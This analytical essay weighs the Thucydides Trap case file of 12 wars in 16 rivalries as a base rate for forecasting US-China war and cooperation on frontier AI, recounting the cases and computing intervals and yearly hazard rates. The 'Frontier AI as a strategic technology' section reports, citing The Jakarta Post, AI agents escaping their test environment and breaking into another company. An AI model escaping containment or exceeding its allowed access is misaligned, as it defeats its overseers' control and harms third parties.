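# Great-power rivalry base rates and the prospects for cooperation on frontier AI

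## The question, and the outcomes a forecast could be about

The "Thucydides Trap" is the danger of war when a growing state threatens to displace the leading one. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularised the phrase, which refers to the Greek historian Thucydides and his account of the war between Athens and Sparta. In Beijing on 14 May 2026, President Xi Jinping asked President Donald Trump whether China and the United States could overcome the trap and find a new model for relations between major powers, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome," according to *Full text* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua's record of the speech.

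Xi had used the phrase for years. Reporter.gr's *Η σημασία της υπέρβασης της «Παγίδας του Θουκυδίδη»* (2026), a Greek article that draws on CNBC, quotes a 2014 interview in which he urged everyone to work together to avoid the trap. A third use in 2026 is less certain. The Cypriot outlet Politis' *Τι είναι η «Παγίδα του Θουκυδίδη» που επανέφερε ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ* places it at a meeting with Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's account of Xi's separate talks with Trump that day, published in People's Daily as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention it. Commentators also disagree about why he likes the phrase, though their disagreement does not affect the number behind it. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, took it as the key to the September summit, whereas the economist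 Chenggang Xu, in Atlantico's *Sommet Chine/État-Unis/Russie* (2026), objects that it hides the Communist Party's monopoly over organised life in China.

That number comes from *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a list by Harvard's Belfer Center of sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. The Belfer Center's *Destined for War*, a page about Allison's book of that name, calls war "the most likely outcome" of such a contest, though it says the book aims to prevent war rather than predict it. In May, Allison said in CNA's *Xi's 'Thucydides' Trap' warning during summit with Trump revives debate* that war was not inevitable but that one would not be wrong to call it likely.

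If states in this position usually fight, each has reason to keep for itself any AI system that could decide the fight, so an agreement on the most powerful systems looks improbable. UDN's *中國應當爭取進入AI時代敘事的主筆地位*, a Taiwanese column, reasons the other way, arguing that AI has given the two countries a common enemy and so made a fight to the death between them unlikely. Both arguments closely link the risk of war to the prospects for agreement on AI, and a forecaster has to begin by treating the two as separate questions.

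### Base rates, reference classes and coding

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which a given outcome occurred. Forecasters use it as a starting point before they look at the details of the current case.

Suppose a family wants to know whether its new kitchen will be ready by the date in the contract. The builder has fitted 20 kitchens and had 5 of them ready on time, so the base rate is 25 per cent. If the family counts only his 8 jobs in old houses like its own, 1 of which was ready on time, the base rate falls to 12.5 per cent. The family has changed the reference class, which is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to count. The base rate also depends on what "ready" means. In 3 of the 20 homes, the owners were cooking by the contract date but still lacked a cupboard door. If those kitchens count as ready, the base rate rises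 to 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. Such decisions are called coding, and they turn history into data by settling which cases count, when each begins and ends, and what outcome each receives.

The answer ranged from 12.5 to 40 per cent even though the builder's record stayed the same. Small numbers make the problem worse. One kitchen among the 8 old houses changes the rate by 12.5 percentage points, and one war among 16 rivalries changes it by a little over 6. The sixteen-case count also depends on how its compilers coded each rivalry's period, ruling power, rising power, domain of competition and outcome. The earliest entry has Portugal as the ruling power, Spain as the rising power, global empire and trade as the domain, and "no war" as the outcome.

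A ruling power is the state that leads in a region or domain, and a rising power is the state whose growth threatens to displace it. In *How America and China Could Stumble to War* (The National Interest), Allison describes the strain between them as structural, meaning it comes from the shift in their relative strength and would exist under other leaders too.

The idea is much older than the phrase. A. F. K. Organski, an American political scientist, set out power transition theory in *World Politics* in 1958. He pictured states as a pyramid, with a few great powers below one dominant state, which benefits most from the international rules. Because states industrialise at different times, they grow at different speeds, and a large late starter can catch up with the leader through growth at home, without conquests or new allies. Organski thought war was most likely when a challenger was nearly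 as powerful as the leader and dissatisfied with the existing rules. A satisfied challenger may overtake the leader peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain. Organski's theory contradicts the balance-of-power view that equal strength keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning. It also matters for choosing a reference class, because a list of rising and ruling powers that ignores satisfaction mixes satisfied and dissatisfied challengers, whose base rates of war may differ widely.

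### Two questions that are easy to run together

The sixteen-case count addresses whether two rivals will fight, not whether they will cooperate on a technology. Xi kept these subjects apart in his September speech. He mentioned the trap at the end of a passage on peaceful coexistence, directly after calling for the two militaries to keep talking and to improve crisis communication. He raised AI in an earlier passage on cooperation, alongside fair treatment for Chinese companies, counternarcotics work and direct flights. The Chinese ministry's account of the May meeting includes the trap but not AI.

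Past rivalries include every combination of the two outcomes, war and arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and they signed a long series of arms control agreements, which are agreements between rivals to limit the making, holding or use of a weapon or military technology. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty and attacked the other two in 1941. Britain and Germany tried and failed to agree on battleships in 1912, and were at war two years later. Britain and the United States let their rivalry lapse in the same period without any agreement on battleships.

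The chance of an agreement depends on more than the chance of war. It equals the chance of war times the share of warring rivals who first reach an agreement, plus the chance of peace times the share of peaceful rivals who reach one. Suppose the chance of war is 75 per cent, as in the sixteen-case count, and take two invented shares: 40 per cent of rivals who end up fighting reach an agreement beforehand, and 80 per cent of those who stay at peace reach one. The chance of an agreement is then 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50. If the invented shares are 10 and 20 per cent instead, it falls to 0.125. The count of wars gives only the chances of war and peace, so estimating the two shares requires a count of agreements.

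The reasons for peace may not carry over to cooperation on technology either. Allison told CNA that the superpowers avoided war because each could destroy the other, and so they had to find some way to live together. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so the same reasoning is some reason to expect them not to fight, but it is a much weaker guide to whether they would limit or share a new technology.

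### Five levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers anything from a meeting to a shared laboratory. The scale below divides it into five levels.

| Level | What the two governments do | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks | Officials discuss the matter and commit to nothing | NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated over troop cuts in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 and signed no treaty |
| 2. Crisis or notification channel | They set up a line for warnings and urgent questions | Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct teletype link in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis |
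| 3. Pledge without verification | Both make a promise, with no agreed means of checking it | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in breach of it |
| 4. Verified limit | Both accept a limit and a way of checking it | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites |
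| 5. Joint development or control | They build or run something together | An Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in 1975, using a mechanism that engineers from both countries had designed |

The levels are ordered roughly by how much each side has to give up or expose. Rivals do not have to move through them in order. Apollo and Soyuz docked twelve years before the missile treaty brought in inspectors. Two governments can also be at level 4 on one technology and level 1 on another in the same year.

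Forecasts usually work best in the form "level 3 or higher", because a government that accepts a verified limit also satisfies a forecast of at least a pledge. The probability of "level 3 or higher" can therefore never be smaller than that of "level 4 or higher". Someone who gives 20 per cent to the former and 30 per cent to the latter has made a logical error, whatever the historical evidence.

### A level, a date and a test

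The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026 shows the problem with forecasting "cooperation" without defining it. According to People's Daily, Trump called there for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) recounts that "super intelligence" is his name for AI in general, a name he had urged the world to adopt in September. Because he listed it with farm products and energy, "cooperation" could mean safety rules or sales. A day later he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays the remark and adds that China's record of the meeting gives little further detail.

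One forecaster might score that remark as a pledge and another as talk. Someone who had predicted in January that the two countries would "cooperate on AI" could have claimed success even before Shenzhen, because the earlier summits had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The continuing dispute over AI chips could equally have been cited to support the opposite prediction. Most of this ambiguity goes away if the forecast specifies the level of cooperation.

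The date by which an outcome must occur matters just as much. Suppose a verified limit has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it arrives within two years is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. Within twenty years it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Two people who quote these figures may seem to disagree when they hold the same view and are only using different deadlines.

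A forecast also needs a test that anyone could apply once the date has passed. For level 4 it might read: "By 31 December 2030 the American and Chinese governments have both signed and published a text that limits the training or use of some class of frontier AI systems and gives each side a stated way to check the other's compliance." A joint statement with no way to check compliance would fail this test, as would an agreement between two companies. A signed and published treaty that still awaits ratification would pass if it met the other conditions. A forecaster could reasonably require ratification too, as long as they decide that before knowing the result.

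### Frontier AI as a strategic technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, analysing documents and operating a computer, rather than a single job such as reading X-rays. Because the frontier moves, a forecast for 2030 is about systems that nobody has built yet.

Governments treat such systems as strategic partly because they have both civilian and military uses. A system that can find a software flaw for the program's owner to repair can also find it for an attacker. In July 2026, AI agents from the American developer OpenAI escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, The Jakarta Post reports. The chips that run these systems have also become a matter of state policy. On 16 November, three days before Trump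 and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Experts cited in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026) thought the rules had closed a loophole that let China use billions of dollars' worth of chips.

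Official concern extends beyond rivalry. In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs cautions that some may read this as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

Three features of frontier AI could move an estimate away from the historical base rate. The first is verification, since checking that a rival is keeping an agreement would involve software and computing power instead of ships or missiles. The second is the size of the stakes, since a lead in AI might be a decisive advantage, large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals. The third is that private companies build frontier AI, whereas states owned the battleships and warheads covered by earlier agreements. The Jakarta Post puts seven large American technology companies'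 spending on frontier AI in 2026 at more than $700 billion, which is larger than every military budget except that of the United States.

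## How the count of twelve wars in sixteen rivalries was made

Allison's team at the Belfer Center tried to find every rivalry between a rising and a ruling power since 1500. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team began with broad histories, such as Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, and political scientists' surveys, such as Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*. It noted each such rivalry in these books, then checked it against the leading accounts of that rivalry. Where historians differed significantly, the team used *The New Cambridge Modern History*, a multi-volume reference work, to decide between them. It avoided original interpretations.

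The project's independent variable, or supposed cause, is a rapid shift in the balance of power between a major ruling power and a rival that could displace it. The ruling power may lead in a region, as the Hapsburg dynasty did in continental Europe in the sixteenth century, or in a domain, as Britain did at sea in the nineteenth. The dependent variable, or outcome, is war, defined as a military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. The team took that threshold from the Correlates of War Project, an academic database.

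War is much easier to code than the shift in power that is supposed to cause it. Historians can estimate deaths, but the Belfer Center concedes that there is no agreed measure of national power. GDP is a starting point, but a state's ability to make another do what it wants also depends on technology, organisation, competent government, ideology and statecraft. Perceptions matter too, since Thucydides blamed Sparta's fear as well as Athens's growth. The Belfer team said it was still collecting measures of both power and perceptions. The method therefore has no numerical threshold for a "rising" country, and a second team using the same books might not choose the same sixteen cases.

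The definition is also narrow. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the Correlates of War data meet the project's criteria. The case file lists six wars from that period: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, Japan's wars with China and Russia, and the two world wars.

### The sixteen cases

The table follows the Belfer Center's case file, including its broad periods.

| | Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
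|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| 2 | First half of 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | War: Hapsburg-Valois Wars (1519–59) |
| 3 | 16th and 17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War: Ottoman-Hapsburg wars (1526–66, 1593–1606, 1683–99) |
| 4 | First half of 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | War: Swedish part of the Thirty Years' War (1630–48) |
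| 5 | Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | War: Anglo-Dutch Wars (1652–74) |
| 6 | Late 17th to mid-18th centuries | France | Great Britain | War: four wars between 1689 and 1763 |
| 7 | Late 18th and early 19th centuries | United Kingdom | France | War: French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars (1792–1802, 1803–15) |
| 8 | Mid-19th century | France (land), United Kingdom (sea) | Russia | War: Crimean War (1853–56) |
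| 9 | Mid-19th century | France | Germany | War: Franco-Prussian War (1870–71) |
| 10 | Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | War: Sino-Japanese War (1894–95) and Russo-Japanese War (1904–05) |
| 11 | Early 20th century | United Kingdom | United States | No war |
| 12 | Early 20th century | United Kingdom, supported by France and Russia | Germany | War: World War I (1914–18) |
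| 13 | Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and United Kingdom | Germany | War: World War II (1939–45) |
| 14 | Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | War: World War II (1941–45) |
| 15 | 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 16 | 1990s–present | United Kingdom and France | Germany | No war |

Each row is one rivalry, however many wars it included. Britain's challenge to France included four wars over 74 years and counts once, as does the single Franco-Prussian War. World War II appears in two rows because Germany and Japan challenged different ruling powers. The file gives no starting year for most rivalries, so the count shows only how many included a war at some point. Hapsburg and Ottoman armies, for example, fought on and off from 1526 to 1699. Estimating the chance of war by 2030 from this record would require first deciding when each rivalry began.

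The list has changed over time. James C. MacDougall traced its history in a 2017 review of Allison's book for the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. Between 2012 and 2014 Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases. In 2015 he cited 12 in 16. The table in Allison's 2017 book has the same totals as the 2015 table, but it swaps one case that ended without war for another.

### Tordesillas and Pearl Harbor

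For most of the fifteenth century Portugal led Europe in exploration and overseas trade. Columbus's voyage of 1492 gave Spain a rival claim, and rumours spread that King John II of Portugal was preparing a fleet to seize the new islands. Spain appealed to Pope Alexander VI, who drew a line about 320 miles west of the Cape Verde Islands and gave Spain any new lands beyond it. Portugal rejected the line. In 1494 the two crowns signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which moved the line further west and gave Portugal trade access to Africa and India. The Belfer Center explains the peace partly by the fact that neither crown could easily afford a war, and partly by the pope's power to threaten a Catholic monarch's legitimacy through excommunication. The two countries had fought in the 1470s, but the Belfer Center left that war out of its count because it saw the war as a Portuguese attempt to inherit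 the throne of Castile, not as a reaction to Spain's rise.

The rivalry between the United States and Japan, by contrast, ended in war. The United States wanted to keep China open to foreign trade, while Japan wanted to dominate the region. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and pushed deep into China in 1937. The United States at first held back, then sent China more aid and tightened sanctions on Japan, which imported almost all its oil, rubber and scrap iron. In August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt imposed an oil embargo. Japan's leaders saw the pressure as a mortal threat and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor that December. Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, said Washington had understood Japan's aims in Asia but misjudged the risks Japan's government would take to achieve them.

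Both rivalries also produced an agreement, the Treaty of Tordesillas in one and the battleship treaty of 1922 in the other, but neither appears in the outcome column. In his review, MacDougall suggests keeping the rivalries but replacing war with another dependent variable, such as whether either power achieved its objectives.

### The claim to have every case

The project says it sought "not a representative sample but the entire universe of cases", and cites the *Oxford Handbook of Political Methodology* for the claim that the usual problems of selection bias do not arise when researchers have the whole universe. Selection bias is error that arises when the way cases are chosen is linked to their outcome. For example, if historians write more about rivalries that led to great wars than about those that faded away, a search through their books will find too many wars.

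The Oxford argument holds only if the search found every case. The Belfer Center describes the file as a work in progress and invites additions, and the project's second phase looks for further cases, including regional contests and those among lesser powers. "The entire universe" is therefore better read as the project's aim than as a description of what it has found. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, criticizes the work for selection bias, unclear definitions and omitted variables.

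### What Allison infers from it

Allison does not convert the count directly into a 75 per cent chance of war. In the Belfer Center's *The Thucydides Trap*, his September 2015 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". In Axios' *The chances of a U.S.-China war* (2018), he told a reporter that the danger had risen but that the chance was still less than 50 per cent.

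In *Is war between America and China inevitable?* (Maclean's), an interviewer suggested to Allison that twelve wars to four peaceful outcomes makes war three times as likely as peace. "No, not inevitable," Allison replied, and explained how such rivalries can lead to war. A rising power comes to feel that it deserves more say and becomes less willing to tolerate old slights, while the ruling power sees it as an ungrateful upstart. Under that strain, an incident that both could normally contain may start a war, as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand did in 1914. Allison told Axios that a third party such as Taiwan could trigger a war between the United States and China.

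Allison also accepts that sixteen cases are too few. Hanania points to an appendix of Allison's book, "Seven Straw Men", which lists this as the fifth objection. Allison agrees with it and disclaims any "iron laws". He wrote the book to "sound the alarm" (The Diplomat, 2017), and a warning can be useful even if the true rate of war is 50 per cent. A forecaster who starts from 75 per cent therefore relies on the figure more than Allison does.

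Allison also supported cooperation on AI between rivals in this position. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argued that the United States and China should start discussing limits at once. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had worked on nuclear arms control under President Richard Nixon. The essay's main evidence was the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow found shared interests even while each was still trying to get ahead. They stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and worked together to keep the bomb from spreading to other states. Because only the United States and China then had the talent and computing power to train the most advanced systems, Kissinger and Allison thought the two governments had a short time in which they could set guidelines for other countries.

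Under the essay's proposal, President Joe Biden and Xi would first meet privately to compare their views of the risks, with advice from a group of American and Chinese scientists. Formal negotiations would come later and lead to an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first steps are at level 1 on the five-level scale, and the agency is at about level 4.

It was much less hopeful about stopping development. According to Kissinger and Allison, no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They thought proposals to pause AI or hand it to a world body would fail for the same reason the American plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946: each would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They also wrote that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is developed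 privately, is difficult to verify, and advances too fast for negotiations that last decades. Unlike the case file, their argument draws on one rivalry in depth and looks at whether the rivals reached agreement.

### How much sixteen cases can show

Twelve divided by sixteen is 75 per cent. To see how much chance might have affected that figure, suppose that every rivalry of this kind has the same underlying probability of war, and that each outcome is independent of the others. A 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard method for small counts, gives the range of underlying probabilities that fit the result reasonably well. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

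(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.75 and n = 16, the interval is 0.702 ± 0.197, or about 51 to 90 per cent. If the underlying probability of war were at the lower limit of 51 per cent, the share of wars in sixteen rivalries would typically differ from it by about 12 percentage points. Twelve wars would be about twice that far above it, which is roughly the largest gap the method allows. A fair coin tossed sixteen times comes up heads twelve or more times in about 4 per cent of trials. The count is therefore some evidence that war is the more common outcome, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of 55 per cent from one of 85.

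If the sixteen rivalries are all that ever occurred and the coding is right, the share that ended in war is exactly 75 per cent, with no margin of error. But the United States and China are not among the sixteen, so a forecaster has to treat the past cases as products of a process that could have turned out differently. Portugal, for example, might have sent its fleet in 1493. The political scientist Braumoeller likewise argues that even when the underlying rate of war stays constant, the number of wars varies by chance from one period to the next. The interval describes uncertainty about this process, not about the past.

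The interval is still too narrow for a forecast because it accounts only for chance. The cases are not independent, since the two rows for World War II belong to one connected conflict and Germany's second challenge grew out of its defeat in the first. The underlying rate may also have changed. Allison's own figure of less than 50 per cent lies below the whole interval, so he must be relying on something besides the count. In the Maclean's interview, he noted that China could deliver 50 or 60 nuclear weapons against the United States, a danger that no ruling power faced in the first fourteen cases. The formula also treats every case as correctly coded. If one war were recoded as "no war", the share would fall to 69 per cent and the interval to about 44 to 86 per cent, which includes rates at which peace is more likely than war.

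## How coding choices change the count

Allison's method has no numerical test for a rising power, so an obvious check is to have another team work from the same books. Graduate students and faculty at New York University did this in a study last updated in September 2025. They kept the Belfer Center's hypothesis, variables, method and literature, and found 21 rivalries instead of 16.

It then removed the rivalries that it considered mainly dynastic or religious, because such quarrels have no counterpart between the United States and China. This eliminated three of its 21 cases, and 12 of the remaining 18 (67 per cent) ended in war. By the same rule, NYU dropped two cases from the Belfer Center's list (France against the Hapsburgs, and France against Britain). Of the 14 cases left, 10 (71 per cent) ended in war.

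The rule excluding religious wars is also a coding choice. NYU kept the wars between the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans, as well as Sweden's war on the Hapsburgs, for which King Gustavus Adolphus raised money as the champion of Europe's Protestants. A stricter reader might call both cases religious, and dropping them would leave 8 wars in 12 cases, or 67 per cent. The two teams' lists differed by at least five cases, but their rates differ by only a few points.

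### Who counts as a ruling or rising power

Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, argues that almost every important word in the project's definition is vague. A "rapid shift" in power could take two years or several decades, and it is unclear whether a 20 per cent fall in the gap between two countries' GDP would qualify if it took ten years, or fifty. He compares this to a problem in psychology, where researchers with too much freedom to choose their cases and measures tended to find what they expected. Many psychologists now publish their plans before they collect data.

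Allison replies that his team used "rise" and "rule" as historians conventionally do. That limits the team's freedom, but those historians were not applying a common standard. Organski's followers do use a numerical threshold, counting a challenger as having reached parity once it has 80 per cent of the leading state's power, but power is itself hard to measure. The political scientist Steve Chan points out that a standard index, based on measures such as steel output and military personnel, put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States shortly before the Soviet Union fell apart. In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, Chan (2021) thinks that talk of China overtaking the United States is premature for the same reason. If he is right, the sixteen cases may be the wrong reference class.

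Critics object most to the entry on Germany's rise since the 1990s. Chan doubts that Britain and France were still ruling powers by then. Hanania notes that all three countries were allies in NATO and the European Union, and asks why the file includes this case but not the American takeover of France's role in Indochina. Removing the German case raises the rate to 12 wars in 15 cases, or 80 per cent.

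Jack Levy, whose survey of great-power wars was one of the Belfer Center's sources, reviewed Chan's 2020 book *Thucydides's Trap?* in *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues. He called it "the most thorough critique to date" of Allison's argument and agreed with Chan that Allison wrongly treats the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany. Their naval race was largely over by 1912, and German leaders most feared Russia's growth. The outcome is still war, so the count does not change, but the case becomes a contest for the European continent rather than for world leadership.

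Levy suspects that regional and global contests lead to war at different rates. The case file lists a domain for each rivalry, so a rough check is possible. Of the seven rivalries whose domain includes the word "global", four ended in war (57 per cent), compared with eight of the other nine (89 per cent). With so few cases, the difference could be chance. Levy leaves open whether China is challenging the United States for Asia or for the world, but a forecaster who uses this list has to decide.

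### Rivalries that the file leaves out

Each peaceful rivalry the search missed would lower the rate. If it missed k of them, the rate is 12/(16 + k), which falls to 50 per cent when k is 8.

Chan names nine candidate pairs of countries. In economic terms at least, Germany overtook Russia; Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany; and China later overtook all five. None of these shifts led to war, and adding all nine pairs would lower the rate to 12 in 25, or 48 per cent. But the case file usually groups ruling powers that faced the same challenger, as it does with Britain and France in the 1990s. Grouped that way, the nine pairs become three cases, and the rate falls only to 12 in 19, or 63 per cent.

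The file also leaves out wars. Chan mentions the Opium Wars against China and the Spanish-American War. Two more appear in the Belfer Center's own narratives, which describe a rising France fighting Spain in the seventeenth century and call Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 a second Thucydides Trap. Adding one war for each of these four rivalries gives 16 in 20 (80 per cent). Adding Chan's peaceful cases as well lowers the rate to 16 in 23 (70 per cent) if they are grouped, or 16 in 29 (55 per cent) if they are not.

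The Belfer Center lists 14 more rivalries that it may add, half of which ended in war. Hanania calculates that including them all would give 19 wars in 30 rivalries, or 63 per cent.

Another gap is East Asia, where the file has no rivalry before the 1890s. Hanania's notes cite "Power Transitions: Thucydides Didn't Live in East Asia", a 2018 article by David Kang and Xinru Ma. A recount would have to code the earlier centuries by the same rules, and it could raise or lower the rate.

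Hanania's deeper objection is that the project chose countries that were already antagonists and then checked how often they fought. He likens this to picking out the most aggressive people in a bar and using their record to predict whether two strong strangers will fight. This is a convincing criticism of the claim that growth alone leads to war. It applies less to a forecast about the United States and China, because they are already antagonists and the record of antagonists is the relevant one. Hanania would answer that either government could choose to give up the rivalry, for example if Washington stopped trying to remain the leading military power in East Asia. A forecaster can account for that by separately estimating the chance that the rivalry continues.

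### Cases that are not separate

Two of the sixteen rows cover the Second World War. Merging them lowers the rate only slightly, from 12 wars in 16 (75 per cent) to 11 in 15 (73 per cent).

Links between the cases affect the margin of error more. Britain or France appears in ten of the sixteen cases, and Germany, including Prussia, is the rising power in four. Some rivalries also helped to cause others. After the Hapsburgs captured King Francis I of France in 1525, he sought an alliance with the Ottoman sultan, whose wars with the Hapsburgs are the next case. If these links mean that the sixteen cases carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the 95 per cent interval around the 75 per cent rate of war widens from 51–90 to 41–93, which includes rates at which peace is more common than war.

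### The recounts together

The intervals below use the Wilson method, as before, and allow only for chance.

| Cases counted | Wars | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| First ten | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Last six | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19–81% |
| After 1945 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–66% |
| Without Germany in the 1990s | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55–93% |
| Second World War merged | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
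| Dynastic and religious cases removed | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| NYU's list, with the same rule | 12 of 18 | 67% | 44–84% |
| With the 14 candidate cases | 19 of 30 | 63% | 46–78% |
| With eight more peaceful cases | 12 of 24 | 50% | 31–69% |

Disputes over which cases to include and which to merge mostly leave the rate between 60 and 80 per cent, which makes a forecast less certain but still useful. Splitting the list by date changes the rate much more.

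### What else caused the wars

Omitted variable bias arises when an analyst credits one cause with the effect of another that tends to accompany it. Chan lists other possible causes of the wars on Allison's list, including domestic politics, arms races and alliances. The war between Athens and Sparta grew out of a dispute between two smaller cities, Corinth and Corcyra, which drew in the larger ones. Chan sees a similar danger in Taiwan today.

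The case file gives this some support. At least six of its twelve wars began over a third country or its throne: Hungary, the Ottoman Empire, Spain, Korea, Serbia and Poland. But such disputes don't by themselves distinguish the wars from the peaceful cases, because peaceful rivals had them too. Britain and the United States quarrelled over Venezuela in 1895, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962.

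Satisfaction with the existing order, which Organski considered decisive, might be a better way to sort challengers. Chan had presented the peace between Britain and the United States as evidence against power transition theory, but Levy points out that the United States was arguably a satisfied challenger. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure satisfaction. They have tried the similarity of countries' alliances and countries' borrowing costs, and both measures have drawn serious objections. Chan warns that people tend to label a country "revisionist", meaning bent on changing the order, after it has fought against their side. A recount that relied on such labels would partly sort challengers by whether they had gone to war.

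Levy also cautions against concluding too much from exceptions, since power shifts could make war much more likely even though some wars have occurred without them and some shifts have passed without war. J. Patrick Rhamey, another contributor to the roundtable, maintains that studies have consistently found war more likely between states of nearly equal power.

The count can be useful for a forecast without identifying the true cause, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. But an omitted cause becomes a serious problem when it has changed since the cases occurred. Hanania gives an example from public health. For most of history, economic downturns came with more deaths, yet Americans' health improved during the Great Depression because the country was by then rich enough to withstand a large fall in output without more deaths. He thinks time is the most important variable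 missing from Allison's analysis.

### From "war at some point" to a yearly rate

Attaching a time period to the 75 per cent requires a hazard rate, which is the chance that war begins in a given year if it has not already begun. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of war within t years is 1 − (1 − h)^t.

If rivalries last 60 years on average, 75 per cent of them involve war, and the annual chance of war, h, is constant, then setting 1 − (1 − h)^60 equal to 0.75 gives h = 1 − 0.25^(1/60), or about 2.3 per cent. The chance of war within ten years is then about 21 per cent, far below the figure people usually quote.

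The 60 years are an assumption. The starting dates in the table below come from the case file's narratives. Each is the date of an early event that marked the challenger's rise or alarmed the ruling power, and other readers could reasonably choose different events.

| Rivalry | Starting event | First war, or end | Years without war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal–Spain | Columbus's voyage, 1492 | Peace, 1494 | 2 |
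| France–Hapsburgs | Charles elected emperor, 1519 | War, 1521 | 2 |
| Hapsburgs–Ottomans | Ottoman conquest of Egypt, 1517 | War, 1526 | 9 |
| Hapsburgs–Sweden | Swedish victory over Russia, 1617 | War, 1630 | 13 |
| Dutch Republic–England | English naval expansion, 1649 | War, 1652 | 3 |
| France–Britain | Glorious Revolution, 1688 | War, 1689 | 1 |
| Britain–France | French Revolution, 1789 | War, 1793 | 4 |
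| France and Britain–Russia | Treaty of Adrianople, 1829 | War, 1853 | 24 |
| France–Germany | Prussian defeat of Denmark, 1864 | War, 1870 | 6 |
| China and Russia–Japan | Meiji Restoration, 1868 | War, 1894 | 26 |
| Britain–United States | US output passes Britain's, about 1872 | Peace, 1903 | 31 |
| Britain–Germany | Wilhelm II dismisses Bismarck, 1890 | War, 1914 | 24 |
| Soviet Union, France and Britain–Germany | Hitler takes power, 1933 | War, 1939 | 6 |
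| United States–Japan | Japan's Twenty-One Demands on China, 1915 | War, 1941 | 26 |
| United States–Soviet Union | Kennan's "Long Telegram", 1946 | Peace, 1991 | 45 |
| Britain and France–Germany | German reunification, 1990 | At peace, 2026 | 36 |

If each rivalry runs from its starting event to the end of its last listed war, or to its peaceful end, the average length is about 40 years rather than 60. (The rivalry between England and the Dutch Republic runs to 1688, the dissolution date in the file.) The shorter average raises the hazard rate to 3.4 per cent a year and the ten-year chance to 29 per cent.

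That is still too low for this list, because the average includes the years after the first war. For example, 173 of the 182 years of rivalry between the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans came after their first war. A better method is to divide the number of first wars by the number of years in which a first war could still have happened. The last column adds up to 258 such years, and 12 first wars in 258 years is 4.7 per cent a year, or about 38 per cent in ten years.

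The result depends heavily on the starting dates. Dating every rivalry's start ten years earlier would lower the rate to 2.9 per cent a year and the ten-year chance to 25 per cent. Many rivalries probably did begin earlier than their coded dates, because people explaining a war tend to start with the events that led to it and leave out earlier peaceful years.

Counting years also makes it possible to include rivalries that have not ended. The rivalry between the United States and China, which Hanania suggests adding as a case without war, is still going on, as is the last rivalry in the file. Neither has a final outcome to count, but a count of years can include the years each has gone without war so far.

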